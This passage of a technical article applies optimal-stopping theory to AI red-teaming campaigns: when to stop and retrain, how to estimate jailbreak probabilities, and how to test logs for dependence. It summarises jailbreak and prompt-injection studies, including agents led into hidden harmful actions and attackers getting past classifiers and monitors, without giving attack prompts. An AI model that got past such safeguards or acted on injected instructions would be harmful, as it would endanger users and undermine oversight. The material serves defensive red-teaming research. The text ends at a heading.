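A team that considers a full run half as good as a win should wait until week 8. This cuts the risk of stopping too soon from 26.1% to 5.9%. As ω approaches one, the target approaches zero, so a team that cares only about missing nothing should not stop before the last week.

*Dynamic Programming and Linear Programming for Odds Problem* (2021) describes a general game in which each round has a set reward for selecting a success. Bruss's problem is the case in which each round's reward equals the probability that no success follows. A team can choose different rewards if it can say what stopping in each week is worth.

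For instance, a team might accept missing one success but not two. *Sum the Multiplicative Odds to One and Stop* (2010) solves how to stop on any of the last few successes. For the last two, the team multiplies the odds of every pair of future rounds and adds up the products. It stops at the first success for which this sum is at most one. In the ten-round campaign, the sum is 1.510 after a success in week 4 and 0.644 after one in week 5, so the team stops at the first success from week 5 onward. It then stops on the last success or the one before it in 67.0% of campaigns.

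A team may also value an early win more than a late one. Grau Ribas extends the odds theorem to let the value of a win depend on the round in which it comes. In one of his examples, every round has the same success probability, and a win is worth the number of rounds left, including the current one. With 30 daily rounds at 10% each, this moves the threshold from day 22 to day 13. Valuing saved time therefore makes a team stop earlier, but a real team may well also value a complete campaign, which makes it stop later.

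### Decisions that the payoff fits

The all-or-nothing payoff is reasonable when stopping triggers one action that the team cannot repeat or undo, such as the developer's single retraining run. Good records do not help there, because a jailbreak found after the run starts is left out of it.

Even here, the developer should check both kinds of loss. Reaching the end of the campaign without having started the run is worth nothing only if the developer can no longer start it, for example because it had reserved computing capacity that it had to start using before then. A developer that can still start on the last day gets a late but complete run, which has some value, so it should use a target of 1 − ω instead of one.

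The other loss is a run that covers, say, nine jailbreaks out of ten. This is arguably close to worthless, especially if the jailbreaks are equally easy to find and equally harmful, because an attacker needs only one that works and can share it. But if the missing one takes weeks of expert work to discover and the other nine do not, the run still gives most of the protection, and scoring it as zero would be a mistake.

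The "last" success is only the last one before the campaign ends, so even after a win the model may have many weaknesses that the campaign would never have reached. Suppose the ten-round team wins by stopping in week 8, and another team then attacks the same model for ten more weeks with a 10% chance of success in each. The second team finds at least one new jailbreak with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The first team's win still stands, because those weeks were not part of its campaign.

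Since the team chooses the last round, it can also raise its chance of winning by planning a shorter campaign. If the ten-round team planned only the first week, it would win with probability 0.8, but it would test the model far less. So when a developer reports that a campaign stopped on its last success, readers learn something about timing but very little about how safe the model is.

### Permission to stop more than once

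A developer with money for several retraining runs, each run counting as one stop, wins if any of them starts on the last success. Matsui and Ano (2012), in *Lower Bounds for Bruss' Odds Problem with Multiple Stoppings*, proved a guaranteed minimum chance of winning for any number of stops. With two stops, the minimum is e^(−1) + e^(−3/2), or 59.1%, the same as in the Poisson campaign. With three, it is e^(−1) + e^(−3/2) + e^(−47/24), or 73.2%.

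These guarantees have stricter conditions than the one for a single stop. As Ano states the theorem, the probability that the campaign finds nothing must be below e^(−3/2), or 22.3%, for two stops, and below e^(−47/24), or 14.1%, for three. The ten-round campaign meets both conditions because it has only a 0.2% chance of finding nothing, but the five-round campaign at 5% per round meets neither.

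Matsui and Ano show that the guarantees are the best possible, because the probability of winning in the secretary problem approaches them as the number of candidates grows. An employer who may choose three candidates, and wins if one of them is the best, should make the first choice no earlier than about 14.1% of the way through the candidates, the second no earlier than 22.3%, and the third no earlier than 36.8%. The limiting probability of winning is the sum of these three fractions, 73.2%, and Matsui and Ano prove that the same relationship holds for any number of choices.

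If the developer can start three runs in the ten-round campaign, it starts one at the first success from week 4 on, another at the next success from week 5 on, and the last at the next success from week 6 on. The chance of winning is 82.3%, compared with 67.0% for two runs and 41.8% for one.

Each extra stop adds less than the one before. A fourth stop raises the general guarantee by nine percentage points, to 82.3%, and a fifth raises it by six more, to 88.3%. The theorem includes no penalty for extra stops, so a developer has to decide separately whether a third retraining run is worth about 15 percentage points.

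### An uncertain last round

The 1/e guarantee assumes that the team knows when the campaign will end, but a developer may bring a release forward or withdraw outside testers' access. This uncertainty can lower the chance of winning to well below 1/e.

The standard example is a secretary problem in which the number of candidates is equally likely to be anything from 1 to *N*. The employer knows *N* but learns the actual number only when the candidates run out. *The Best-or-Worst and the Postdoc problems with random number of candidates* (2018) shows that for large *N*, the employer should let about *N*/e² candidates pass (13.5% of the maximum) and wins with probability 2/e² (27.1%).

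The threshold comes earlier because later candidates may never appear. Suppose the employer has just seen the best candidate so far at position *i*. In the ordinary problem with *N* candidates, the chance of exactly one more "best so far" candidate, divided by the chance of none, is about ln(*N*/*i*). When the end is uncertain, this ratio is only half as large, so it falls to one when ln(*N*/*i*) is 2 rather than 1. The threshold is therefore *N*/e² instead of *N*/e.

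More choices make up for much of the loss. Ano proved in October 2026 that, with the same uncertainty about the end, the limiting chance of winning is 47.3% with two choices and 62.1% with three. An employer therefore does better with two choices and an uncertain end than with one choice and a known end.

The same theory applies to the ten-round campaign if it is equally likely to end after any of its ten weeks. Ano's formula puts the threshold at week 4, and the team wins with probability 0.275. A team that ignored the uncertainty and kept its threshold at week 6 would win with probability 0.197, partly because half of all campaigns would end before that week.

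Not knowing how many findings there will be is less harmful than not knowing when the campaign will end. *New developments of the odds theorem* describes Bruss's 1984 "1/e-law", which shows that an employer who doesn't know the number of candidates can still choose the best one with probability at least 1/e. The model assumes that candidates arrive at independent random times that follow a known distribution, so the employer can wait for a set share of the period to pass instead of a set share of the candidates. A red team with a firm end date could do the same when looking for its most severe finding, if a finding's severity is unrelated to when it is discovered.

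Ano's results for an uncertain end date assume that the date is independent of the successes. A manager breaks that assumption by cancelling a campaign after three quiet weeks or extending it after a serious finding. The number of rounds left then depends on the campaign's results so far, so a threshold that the team calculated beforehand may no longer be the best one.

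## Finding the probabilities the rule needs

The ten-round team could set its threshold at week 6 because it knew the probability of success in every week. A real team has to estimate those probabilities from earlier campaigns, rounds it has already run, or experiments on jailbreaks. Some errors in the estimates barely matter, while others reduce the team's wins by a third.

### What wrong estimates cost

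Suppose every estimate is half the true value, so that the team puts week 10 at 0.05 instead of 0.10 and week 4 at 0.25 instead of 0.50. The team's backward sum of odds is 0.814 at week 5 and 1.147 at week 4, so it sets the threshold at week 4. The team expects to win 40.5% of the time but wins only 28.6%.

Now suppose the team's estimates for the last few weeks are double the true values, at 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 for weeks 10, 9 and 8. The sum of the odds, added backward from week 10, reaches 1.345 at week 8, which becomes the threshold. The team expects to win 45.2% of the time but wins only 32.9%.

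| Estimates | Threshold | Expected wins | Actual wins | Stops too soon | Runs to the end without stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the true values | Week 4 | 40.5% | 28.6% | 61.8% | 9.6% |
| Correct | Week 6 | 41.8% | 41.8% | 26.1% | 32.1% |
| Double the true values | Week 8 | 45.2% | 32.9% | 5.9% | 61.2% |

The expected figures look good in all three rows, so a team can't detect the error by checking its own calculation. Low estimates make the team stop too soon and miss jailbreaks, while high estimates make it test for longer than necessary. A developer worried about missing jailbreaks should therefore prefer estimates that are somewhat too high.

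Smaller errors do little harm. If all the estimates are wrong by the same factor, the threshold stays at week 6 as long as they are no more than 18% too low or 11% too high. Estimates 40% too low or 60% too high move it by only one week, which lowers the chance of stopping correctly by at most four percentage points. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel because the threshold depends only on the sum of the odds.

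### What earlier runs can guarantee

Yoshinaga and Kawase study a team that knows none of the probabilities but may have the results of earlier runs. Each earlier run is a complete pass through the same rounds, with independent results, and each round has the same probability of success as in the current run. They judge a rule by how well it performs under the probabilities least favorable to it.

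With no earlier run, no rule can guarantee a fixed positive chance of winning for campaigns of every length. An adversary can pick a round *j* at random, make every round up to *j* certain to succeed, and make every later round certain to fail. The team can't tell that round *j* was the last success until the next round fails, when it is too late to stop at *j*. It can win only by guessing *j*, with probability 1/*n*, which is 10% for ten rounds and 1% for a hundred. A team that knew the probabilities would win every time. A red team could face something similar if a model broke every day until the developer patched it without telling the testers.

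A single earlier run raises the guaranteed chance of stopping at the last success from zero to 1/4. Under Yoshinaga and Kawase's rule, the team finds the round of the second-last success in the earlier run, then stops the new run at the first success after that round number. For example, if the earlier run had successes in rounds 1, 2, 4 and 7, the second-last was in round 4, so the team stops at the first success from round 5 onward. If the earlier run had fewer than two successes, the team stops at the first success in the new run.

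This rule wins at least 25% of the time whenever the odds add up to at least 0.366. No rule can guarantee more than 25% from one earlier run, even a rule that makes random choices, as Nuti and Vondrák proved in 2023. Two tiny campaigns explain why the threshold has to fall after the second-last success and no later than the last one:

- In a two-round campaign where round 1 always succeeds and round 2 never does, the earlier run has one success, in round 1. A team that starts looking only after that round finds nothing.
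- If both rounds always succeed, a team that starts looking at the second-last success stops in round 1 and misses round 2.

Nuti and Vondrák's own rule helps explain the figure of 1/4. If the two latest successes across the old and new runs are in different rounds, each is equally likely to belong to either run. With probability 1/4, the latest is in the new run and the one before it is in the old run. In that case, a team wins by stopping at the first success after the old run's last one. When the rule is adapted to the last-success problem, the team tosses a coin to decide whether a success in the same round as the old run's last one also counts. Yoshinaga and Kawase's rule needs no coin toss and covers more campaigns, because Nuti and Vondrák's guarantees 1/4 only if the odds add up to at least 0.5.

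In most campaigns, the single-run rule does better than its worst case. In the ten-round campaign, it wins 30.3% of the time, compared with 41.8% for a team that knows the probabilities. The order of the rounds also matters. In the related problem of picking the largest of several random values after seeing one sample of each, *Exact Tightness for Single-Sample Max-Prob Prophet Secretary* (2026) puts the best guarantee for rules based on rank alone at 50.2% when the values arrive in random order.

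A more obvious way to use one earlier run is to estimate the probabilities from it and apply the odds theorem. The team would choose one estimate for rounds that failed last time and a higher one for rounds that succeeded. Yoshinaga and Kawase prove that no choice of the two estimates can guarantee a 1/4 chance of stopping on the last success.

1. Suppose the estimate for failed rounds is above zero, say 0.05. Each such round then adds odds of 1/19. In a twenty-round campaign where round 1 always succeeds and the other nineteen never do, those nineteen rounds add up to one. The threshold falls at round 2, after the only success, and the team always loses.
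2. Suppose the estimate for successful rounds is below 0.5, so that its odds are below one. In a campaign of two certain successes, the team thinks it is safe to stop at the first, and again always loses.
3. The only remaining choice is zero for failed rounds and at least 0.5 for successful ones. The threshold is then the last success of the earlier run. If round 1 is certain to succeed and every other round has probability 2/*n*, this wins at most about 24.5% of the time in a long campaign.

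In the ten-round campaign, the third choice wins 29.7% of the time, almost as often as the better rule. The first two choices are more dangerous, because an estimate above zero for every failed round looks like ordinary caution.

With more earlier runs, the guarantee can come as close to 1/e as the team likes. Yoshinaga and Kawase again avoid estimating each round separately, because many small errors could add up in a long campaign. Their rule estimates how often the rest of the campaign has no more successes. Suppose a team has 20 earlier runs and chooses a safety margin of 0.05. The threshold is the earliest round after which at least nine of the 20 runs had no more successes, since 9/20 is the smallest possible share above 1/e + 0.05. In the ten-round campaign, there are no more successes 32.1% of the time after week 5 and 45.9% after week 6. With enough earlier runs, the rule picks week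 6, as the odds theorem does.

The number of runs needed for a given guarantee doesn't depend on the length of the campaign, but it grows quickly as the permitted shortfall shrinks. The proven bound on the shortfall falls with the fourth root of the number of runs, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many runs.

No finite number of earlier runs guarantees the full 1/e chance of winning. The proof compares two campaigns. In the first, round 1 is certain to succeed and no later round can. The second is the same except that each later round has a small chance of success, 2/*n*. If no later round succeeded in any of the earlier runs, the team can't tell which campaign it is in, and a rule that does well enough in the first loses too often in the second. With five earlier runs, this example forces a shortfall of only about four in a million. A bigger problem for red teams is that they rarely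 have even one earlier run of the same campaign.

### Learning the probability during the campaign

A team without earlier runs can estimate the probabilities from the current one if it knows how they are related across rounds. Bruss and Louchard (2008), in *The Odds-algorithm based on sequential updating and its performance*, assume that round *k* succeeds with probability *p* × f_k, and that the team knows every f_k but not *p*. In their clinical trial example, *p* is the success rate of a treatment and f_k adjusts it for the health of patient *k*. For a red team, f_k could reflect the number of testers working that week or a decline in success rates seen in other campaigns. Bruss and Louchard allow only one unknown number because many applications have just 10 or 15 rounds, too few to estimate more.

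The team estimates *p* by dividing the number of successes so far by the sum of the f_k so far. After each round, it uses this estimate to calculate the odds for all remaining rounds. Once those odds add up to less than one, the team fixes its threshold and stops at the first success from that round on.

This method can help the team whose estimates were all half the true values. The team treats those estimates as the f_k and *p* as an unknown correction factor, whose true value is 2. For the first three weeks it expected 0.40 + 0.35 + 0.30, or 1.05 successes. If it gets two, it estimates the correction factor as 2/1.05, or 1.90, and the threshold moves from week 4 to week 6. With three successes the threshold moves to week 7, and with one or none it stays at week 4. A team that corrects once, after week 3, wins 38.4% of the time, compared with 28.6% without the correction.

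The method is weakest at the start. If all rounds have the same probability of success and the first one fails, the estimate of that probability is zero. The estimated odds for the remaining rounds are then also zero, so the team sets its threshold at round 1 and stops at the next success, however early. Bruss and Louchard therefore consider a delay of several opening rounds in which the team only learns.

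Bruss and Louchard tested the updating method with and without a delay before stopping is allowed. Their test campaigns had 15 rounds and a constant probability *p*, drawn from six distributions that peaked at values from 1/16 to 7/8. For the lowest peak, no delay was needed. For the other five, it was best to allow stopping only from round 10, 11 or 12. They call the results without a delay "definitively bad". With the best delay, the method performed nearly as well as a Bayesian rule, which starts from the true distribution of *p* and needs far more computation. They warn that campaigns of six rounds or fewer give unreliable estimates. They recommend always using the updating method and describe the delay as a slight improvement, but in these tests it was essential for five of the six distributions.

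Paindaveine's rule uses the estimate only when a success occurs, so the team doesn't have to choose a delay. The team stops at a success in round *t* if the share of successful rounds so far is below 1/(*n* − *t* + 1). This share is at least 1/*t* at any success, so the team never stops in the first half of the campaign.

Bruss and Louchard could not say how far their method falls short of the best possible, but Paindaveine does so for his version. If *p* is not close to zero, the largest gap between his rule and one that knows *p* approaches 0.085/√*n* as the number of rounds *n* grows. That is about 1.6 percentage points for 30 rounds and 0.9 for 100. In the limit, no rule that lacks *p* has a smaller worst-case gap. A team that estimates *p* from the first quarter of the campaign and stops updating it doubles the worst-case gap.

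The result fails when *p* is so low that the team can expect only about one success in the whole campaign, as when it attacks a very resistant model. Take 100 rounds with a success probability of 0.005 each. The odds add up to about 0.5, so a team that knows *p* stops at its first success and wins 30.4% of the time. The updating team passes over any success in the first 50 rounds and wins about 18.2% of the time. Paindaveine proves that, without knowing *p*, no rule can match the informed team across all such low probabilities, because there is too little data to tell those probabilities apart.

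A wrong assumption about the f_k can do as much harm as a wrong *p*. Consider the 30-day campaign that finds new jailbreaks on days 2, 3, 7, 12 and 21. A team that assumes a constant probability estimates it on day 21 as 5/21, or 0.238. The odds for the nine remaining days then total 2.81, so the team continues, finds nothing more and loses. Another team assumes that its chance of success falls linearly, to one-thirtieth of its day 1 value by day 30. On day 21, it estimates that the odds for the remaining days total only 0.58. Having correctly continued after the earlier successes, it stops on day 21 and wins.

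A team could also start from a probability distribution for *p* and revise it after each round. The rounds are then no longer independent from the team's point of view, and Ano shows that looking only one step ahead is generally not enough. A team allowed several stops has to find the best rule by working backwards through the possible histories.

### Estimates from jailbreak experiments

Automated attacks produce far more data than a campaign of 10 or 30 rounds. Two recent methods, both tested on a large scale, use such data to predict how well a model will resist repeated attempts.

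Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) predict how many harmful requests an attacker can get a model to answer after many attempts at each one, in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They assume that each request has its own fixed chance of success per attempt. Some requests succeed almost every time and others almost never. They model how these chances vary across requests with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β.

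The method counts the successes in a small number of attempts on each request, then finds the α and β that fit the counts best. The easy requests break early, so those that remain unbroken are increasingly hard. For large numbers of attempts, this gives a simple formula for going from *n* attempts per request to *N*:

share still unbroken after *N* attempts ≈ share unbroken after *n* attempts × (*n*/*N*)^α.

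Suppose 100 attempts per request leave 25% of requests unbroken and α is 0.37. After 1,000 attempts per request, the unbroken share should be 25% × 0.1^0.37, or 10.7%.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. They combined three automated attackers, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) and two automated judges that decided whether an attempt had succeeded. For each of the 12 combinations, they ran 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true success rates. They then predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts from a sample of 100, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points.

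The usual alternative takes each request's observed success rate as its true rate, and its average error was 12.04 points. It fails because a request that fails on all 100 attempts gets an estimated chance of zero, so the method predicts that it will never break, however many more attempts are made. In one combination, this method predicted that 77.2% of requests would break and the Beta method predicted 89.4%, while the true figure was 92.6%.

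The Beta distribution passed the statistical test of fit in nine of the 12 combinations. The remaining errors underestimated the risk more often than they overestimated it, and the largest was about six points. Feng and colleagues didn't test the most expensive frontier models, so the method's accuracy is less certain where successes are very rare.

To use these predictions in the odds rule, a team could count the first break of each listed request as a success. In the example above, with 159 requests and 1,000 attempts on each, the formula predicts one more first break after about attempt 860. If the team treats first breaks as a Poisson process, it should stop at the first one after that point.

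However, many of these first breaks would exploit the same weakness, so they would not be new jailbreaks. The method also keeps the attacker fixed, whereas a human team that stops getting results tries something else. The method estimates how often known attacks work on given requests, but a red team needs to know how often it will find a new jailbreak.

In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) predict, for each prompt, a lower bound on the number of responses it takes to get the first unsafe one. With a 90% target, the true number should be at least as high as the bound for 90% of new prompts.

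The main difficulty is that many prompts produce no unsafe response before the testing budget runs out. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. Davidov and colleagues adapt the statistical methods used in such trials. They train a model to predict the waiting time until an unsafe response, then correct its predictions using separate prompts. They also choose how many responses to generate for each of those prompts to make the bounds as stable as the budget allows.

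They tested it on 99,442 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of half-sentences for a model to complete. They generated about 30 million responses with Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, and used an automatic classifier to label the toxic ones. At every budget they tried, the share of prompts that met the bound was close to the 90% target and varied little between runs. A simpler way of allocating the budget gave unreliable bounds at small budgets, and the uncorrected predictions were too conservative.

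This method suits red teaming because it allows repeated attempts on the same prompt to influence one another, so the guarantee still holds when an attacker revises a prompt after every failure. But the prompts must be independent draws from the same source as future prompts, and the team can't change a prompt's budget in response to what the model produces. The 90% figure is an average over all prompts, so a team can't pick out the prompts with the highest bounds and expect 90% of those bounds to hold.

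Davidov and colleagues estimate when the model's first failure will come, but the last-success problem depends on what follows each success. The waiting time gives the success probability *p* only if attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, because its average is then 1/*p*. A lower bound on the waiting time would then give a high estimate of *p* and so a later threshold, which is the safer error for a developer worried about missed jailbreaks. When attempts influence one another, the bound is of little use for predicting how many more successes will come.

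### Why past campaigns are poor samples

All these methods assume that the data come from the situation the team now faces. Feng and colleagues state that their fitted values describe one combination of attacker, model, judge and set of requests, and may change if the requests do. With the same attacker and judge, α was 0.16 for GPT-4.1-mini and 1.44 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so going from 100 to 1,000 attempts would break about 31% of the remaining requests on the first model and 96% on the second. Changing only the judge lowered α from 0.81 to 0.54 in one case.

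A developer who patches a model between campaigns makes a similar change. The old jailbreaks no longer work, so success rates from the earlier campaign are probably too high for the new one. The team would then set its threshold too late, as in the example with doubled estimates. If a stronger team attacks an unchanged model, the old rates are too low, so the team would set its threshold too early and miss jailbreaks.

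Repeating the campaign with the same model and team doesn't solve this. The testers have already found many of the easy weaknesses, which no longer count as new, so the second campaign's probabilities differ from the first's. The closest substitute for a true earlier run would be a campaign by a different team of similar skill, on the same version of the model, with neither team seeing the other's results. Few developers are likely to pay for an extra campaign just to choose a better stopping point for the main one.

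A more realistic plan is to take only the shape of the decline from earlier campaigns and estimate its level from the current one, using Bruss and Louchard's method. This works if a patch or a new team changes all the probabilities by roughly the same factor. A patch that removes the easy weaknesses but leaves the hard ones would change the shape as well, so the first few weeks of the new campaign would give a misleading estimate of the last few.

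## Checking a campaign's record for dependence

Good estimates of each round's probability are not enough if the rounds influence one another. Discoveries in red teaming can depend on one another in three ways:

- Common cause: the model is weak or strong throughout, and the team does not know which, so each result is evidence about all the others.
- Reuse: a success teaches attackers a method that works again, which makes the next success more likely.
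- Repair or exhaustion: the developer patches a weakness or the team uses it up, which makes the next success less likely.

Published campaigns contain signs of all three, although few publish the round-by-round results that a proper test needs.

### Models that are weak or strong throughout

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran automated attacks on three Anthropic models, using the same 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models rated the response harmful. One type of attack, which made a single attempt per request and ignored the model's replies, succeeded on 3.0% of requests against Claude Opus 4.8, 0.42% against Fable 5 and 7.63% against Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. Franco used a different attacker model against Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the gap.

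Suppose a team faces a new model that is equally likely to resemble Fable 5 or Fable 5.1, and that each round makes one such attempt on each of 20 requests. If the attempts are independent, a round succeeds with probability 8.1% against a model like Fable 5 and 79.6% against one like Fable 5.1. Before the campaign, the team should put the chance of success in any round at 43.8%. If the first round succeeds, the model probably resembles Fable 5.1, and the chance for the second round rises to 73.0%. If the first round fails, the chance for the second drops to 21.1%. The model and the attackers are the same in both rounds, so the chance changes only because the team has learned something about the model.

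Success rates also vary within a model. Against Opus 4.8, an adaptive attack, which uses the model's replies to choose its next attempt, succeeded on 18.6% of child-safety requests but only 3.3% of intellectual-property requests. A static attack succeeded in 0.17% of attempts overall. A team that spends one week on each harm category or type of attack could therefore see long streaks of successes and failures even if no attempt affected any other.

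How often a model replies at all can also be a shared cause. The adaptive attack succeeded on 8.5% of requests against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5. Among requests that drew a reply, the rates were almost equal, at 10.1% and 9.7%. The judge is another shared cause, because a lenient judge raises the success rate of every round in the campaign. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five attack methods under different judges. One method's success rate against GPT-4o was 86.8% by its own judge and 17.6% when three judges had to agree.

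When successes are rare, a team may not be able to tell a weak model from a strong one. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report human red teaming of four versions of Anthropic's classifiers, filters that block dangerous content. They counted a finding as high-risk if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight harmful questions.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk findings | Findings expected if all versions had the same rate |
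|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 8.6 |
| Classifier that reads questions and answers together | 226,000 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 7.1 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 2.5 |

Findings per attempt fell almost fourfold from the earlier classifiers to the final version. But a chi-squared test gives a p-value of about 0.27, which means that four equally strong versions would show differences at least this large about a quarter of the time.

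The campaigns differed in more than their classifiers. For the last two, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers practice material. No tester in the reward programme found a jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions from the two-stage version, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The team's skill is therefore another common cause, and a run of failures may mean only that the team is weak.

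### Methods that work again

Large public competitions give the clearest evidence of reuse. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 participants tried to make AI agents take harmful actions without revealing them to the user. They made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. For every model, total successes rose roughly linearly with attempts, which suggests that each model's success rate stayed nearly constant.

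For three models, the line was steeper between about 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found effective methods and were reusing them. Sharp rises for two other models coincided with the discovery of attacks that worked on many targets. One participant produced all 63 successes in the largest group of near-identical attacks, across 21 scenarios and nine models. A steady average over thousands of attempts is of little help to a team predicting the next few rounds, because the discovery of one such attack could produce a burst of successes.

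How organisers handle duplicates affects how much reuse appears in the record. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact copies of an attack on the same model and scenario, but they still counted an attack as new if one word had changed or if it was used on another model. Prizes also affect reuse. An earlier competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), rewarded participants partly for their total number of successes, which gave them a reason to repeat whatever worked.

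That competition drew almost 2,000 participants, who made 1.8 million attempts over four weekly waves. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. OpenAI's o3 joined late, after participants had had time to develop their methods on other models, and the paper warns that this may have inflated the measured success rate of attacks on it. When the organisers later reran 4,700 selected attacks, a single attempt per scenario broke between 20% and 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and ten attempts broke nearly all of them on most models.

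A successful attack's chance of working on other models depends on which model it first beat. In the tests by Dziemian and colleagues, attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked on each of the other competition models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten the much less robust Qwen3 VL 235B never worked on Opus 4.5. A team that attacks several models in one campaign should therefore expect a success against the most robust one to raise its chances in many later rounds.

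Keeping attackers apart may not prevent reuse. The evaluation group METR reported in August 2026 that automated attackers assumed to be isolated may share information.

### Patched and used-up weaknesses

A patch during a campaign makes later success less likely, so a team that wants independent rounds should ask the developer not to change the model until the campaign ends. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a public demo during which the company did not change the classifiers. Over seven days in February 2025, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight harmful questions.

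Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, and four participants did on the sixth and seventh. If each of the four had been equally likely to finish on any of the seven days, independently of the others, all four would have finished in the last two days only 0.7% of the time. The late finishes don't show that the participants learned from one another, though. People working alone could also have finished late, because eight questions take time to work through and Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day.

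Slow discoveries also make rounds dependent. In the study by Cunningham and colleagues, the only high-risk finding against the final classifiers took 30 hours of work. If a round is one day, a finding like that spans several rounds, and the failures on Monday and Tuesday may be steps towards a success on Thursday. Longer rounds would reduce this problem.

Developers more often repair a model between campaigns. Anthropic designed the second classifier in the table to fix weaknesses that testers had found in the earlier ones, and the rate of high-risk findings fell by about half. This is weak evidence that the repair worked, because there were so few findings. If the two versions were equally strong, a split at least this favourable to the second would still occur about 25% of the time.

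A new version can also make some attacks harder and others easier. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the success rate of Franco's adaptive attack on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, while the single-attempt attack's success rate across all requests rose from 0.42% to 7.63%.

Whether a red team can run out of successes depends on what it counts as one. Participants in the 2026 competition made about 1,670 successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro and broke all 37 scenarios. They could have continued if every successful attack counts, but if only the first break of each scenario counts, no further success was possible after the 37th. By the second count, Claude Opus 4.5 still had 24 unbroken scenarios when the competition ended.

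A falling success rate isn't always a sign of exhaustion. In Franco's adaptive attacks on Fable 5, 247 of 477 successes came at the first of three steps. The requests left for the later steps are harder, as in the Beta-based risk estimates, even if earlier attempts have taught the attacker nothing.

### Evidence that attackers learn little

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested whether an automated attacker at Google learned from its failures. The attacker had up to ten steps to get past a monitor and obtain a harmful response. After each step, it was told whether the attempt had passed the monitor and whether it had worked. The researchers ran this 20 times on each of 100 requests.

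The researchers compared the adaptive procedure with repeating the first step. If *M* of the 20 runs succeed at the first step, the estimated chance of at least one success in ten independent repetitions is 1 − (1 − *M*/20)^10. For *M* = 4, this is 89%. In total across all requests, repetition did better than the adaptive procedure at every number of steps above one. It still did better after the researchers improved the attacker's instructions and raised its first-step success rate from 20% to 26%.

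If anything, the formula underestimates how well repetition does. Twenty runs give only a rough estimate of the success probability, and because the curve flattens as that probability rises, random errors in the estimate lower the calculated chance on average. In another version, the attacker also saw successes and failures from other runs, and did only negligibly better than repetition.

Zhang and colleagues found something similar in conversational attacks. They compared repeated random draws from one fixed strategy with a prepared set of different strategies. Both eventually succeeded on about the same share of 159 requests, and the fixed strategy needed fewer runs. Using the model's replies within a conversation may still help, since the two strongest methods in their controlled comparison chose each message based on the conversation so far. A team can keep this learning inside a single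 round by scoring the whole conversation as one attempt.

Both results concern automated attackers working on one request at a time. In the competitions, people carried successful methods from one target to another. So reusing successes across targets probably threatens independence more than learning from failures on a single target does.

### A check on a 40-round log

A team can look for dependence in its own log if it records the model version, judge, testers, number of attempts and harm category for each round, along with the weakness behind each finding. It should also record technical faults, because they could put a false streak of failures in the log. In the 2026 competition, for example, one model's successes levelled off for a while because its interface was unavailable. In the demo, Anthropic's automatic grader refused to grade about 10% of the submissions for one question.

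Every round should use the same amount of effort. When Zhang and colleagues restricted one method to ten exchanges with the model and limited its retries, its success rate against GPT-5 fell from 81.1% to 45.9%. Rounds with different budgets can be independent, but they do not have the same probability of success.

The simplest check is whether successes tend to follow successes. Suppose a log has 40 rounds, 12 of them successes, and starts and ends with a failure. The 39 pairs of neighbouring rounds are as follows.

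| | Next round succeeds | Next round fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a success | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| After a failure | 5 | 22 | 27 |

The success rate is 58% after a success and 19% after a failure. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a pattern at least this strong if the previous result made no difference. It keeps the totals fixed and adds up the chances of seven or more successes after a success:

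sum over *x* from 7 to 12 of C(12, *x*) × C(27, 12 − *x*) / C(39, 12) = 0.019.

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The one-sided p-value is therefore about 0.02.

Fisher's test treats the 39 pairs as separate observations, although neighbouring pairs share a round. The team can avoid this problem by considering every order of the 12 successes and 28 failures. Only 0.8% of these orders have seven or more successes that directly follow a success. By either method, chance alone would be unlikely to produce such streaks if all 40 rounds had the same probability of success.

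### How a declining rate imitates dependence

That last condition matters because independent rounds with a falling success rate also produce streaks. If a team succeeds with probability 0.70 in each of the first 15 rounds and 0.06 in each of the remaining 25, it can expect 12 successes, about seven of them right after another success. These figures match those in the log, even though no round in this example influences any other.

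The table of pairs can't separate the two explanations. Consider two logs that both produce it:

- Log A has successes in rounds 4–6, 13–15, 22–24, 30–31 and 37.
- Log B has successes in rounds 2–5, 7–9, 11–12, 14–15 and 30.

To allow for a falling success rate, the team can split each log into two halves of 20 rounds and shuffle the results only within each half, which keeps the number of successes in each half the same. Only 0.4% of such shuffles of Log A have as many successes directly after a success as the real log, compared with 18.5% for Log B. The streaks in Log B are therefore mostly what a falling success rate would produce, while those in Log A need another explanation, such as reuse or a change of testers.

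The decline in Log B could be a sign of dependence. The rounds can still be independent if the team planned from the start to try its best ideas first, as in the ten-round campaign, but not if the rate fell because early successes used up the weaknesses. Both causes produce the same log, so the team has to check its plan and what it actually attacked.

### Grouping findings into families

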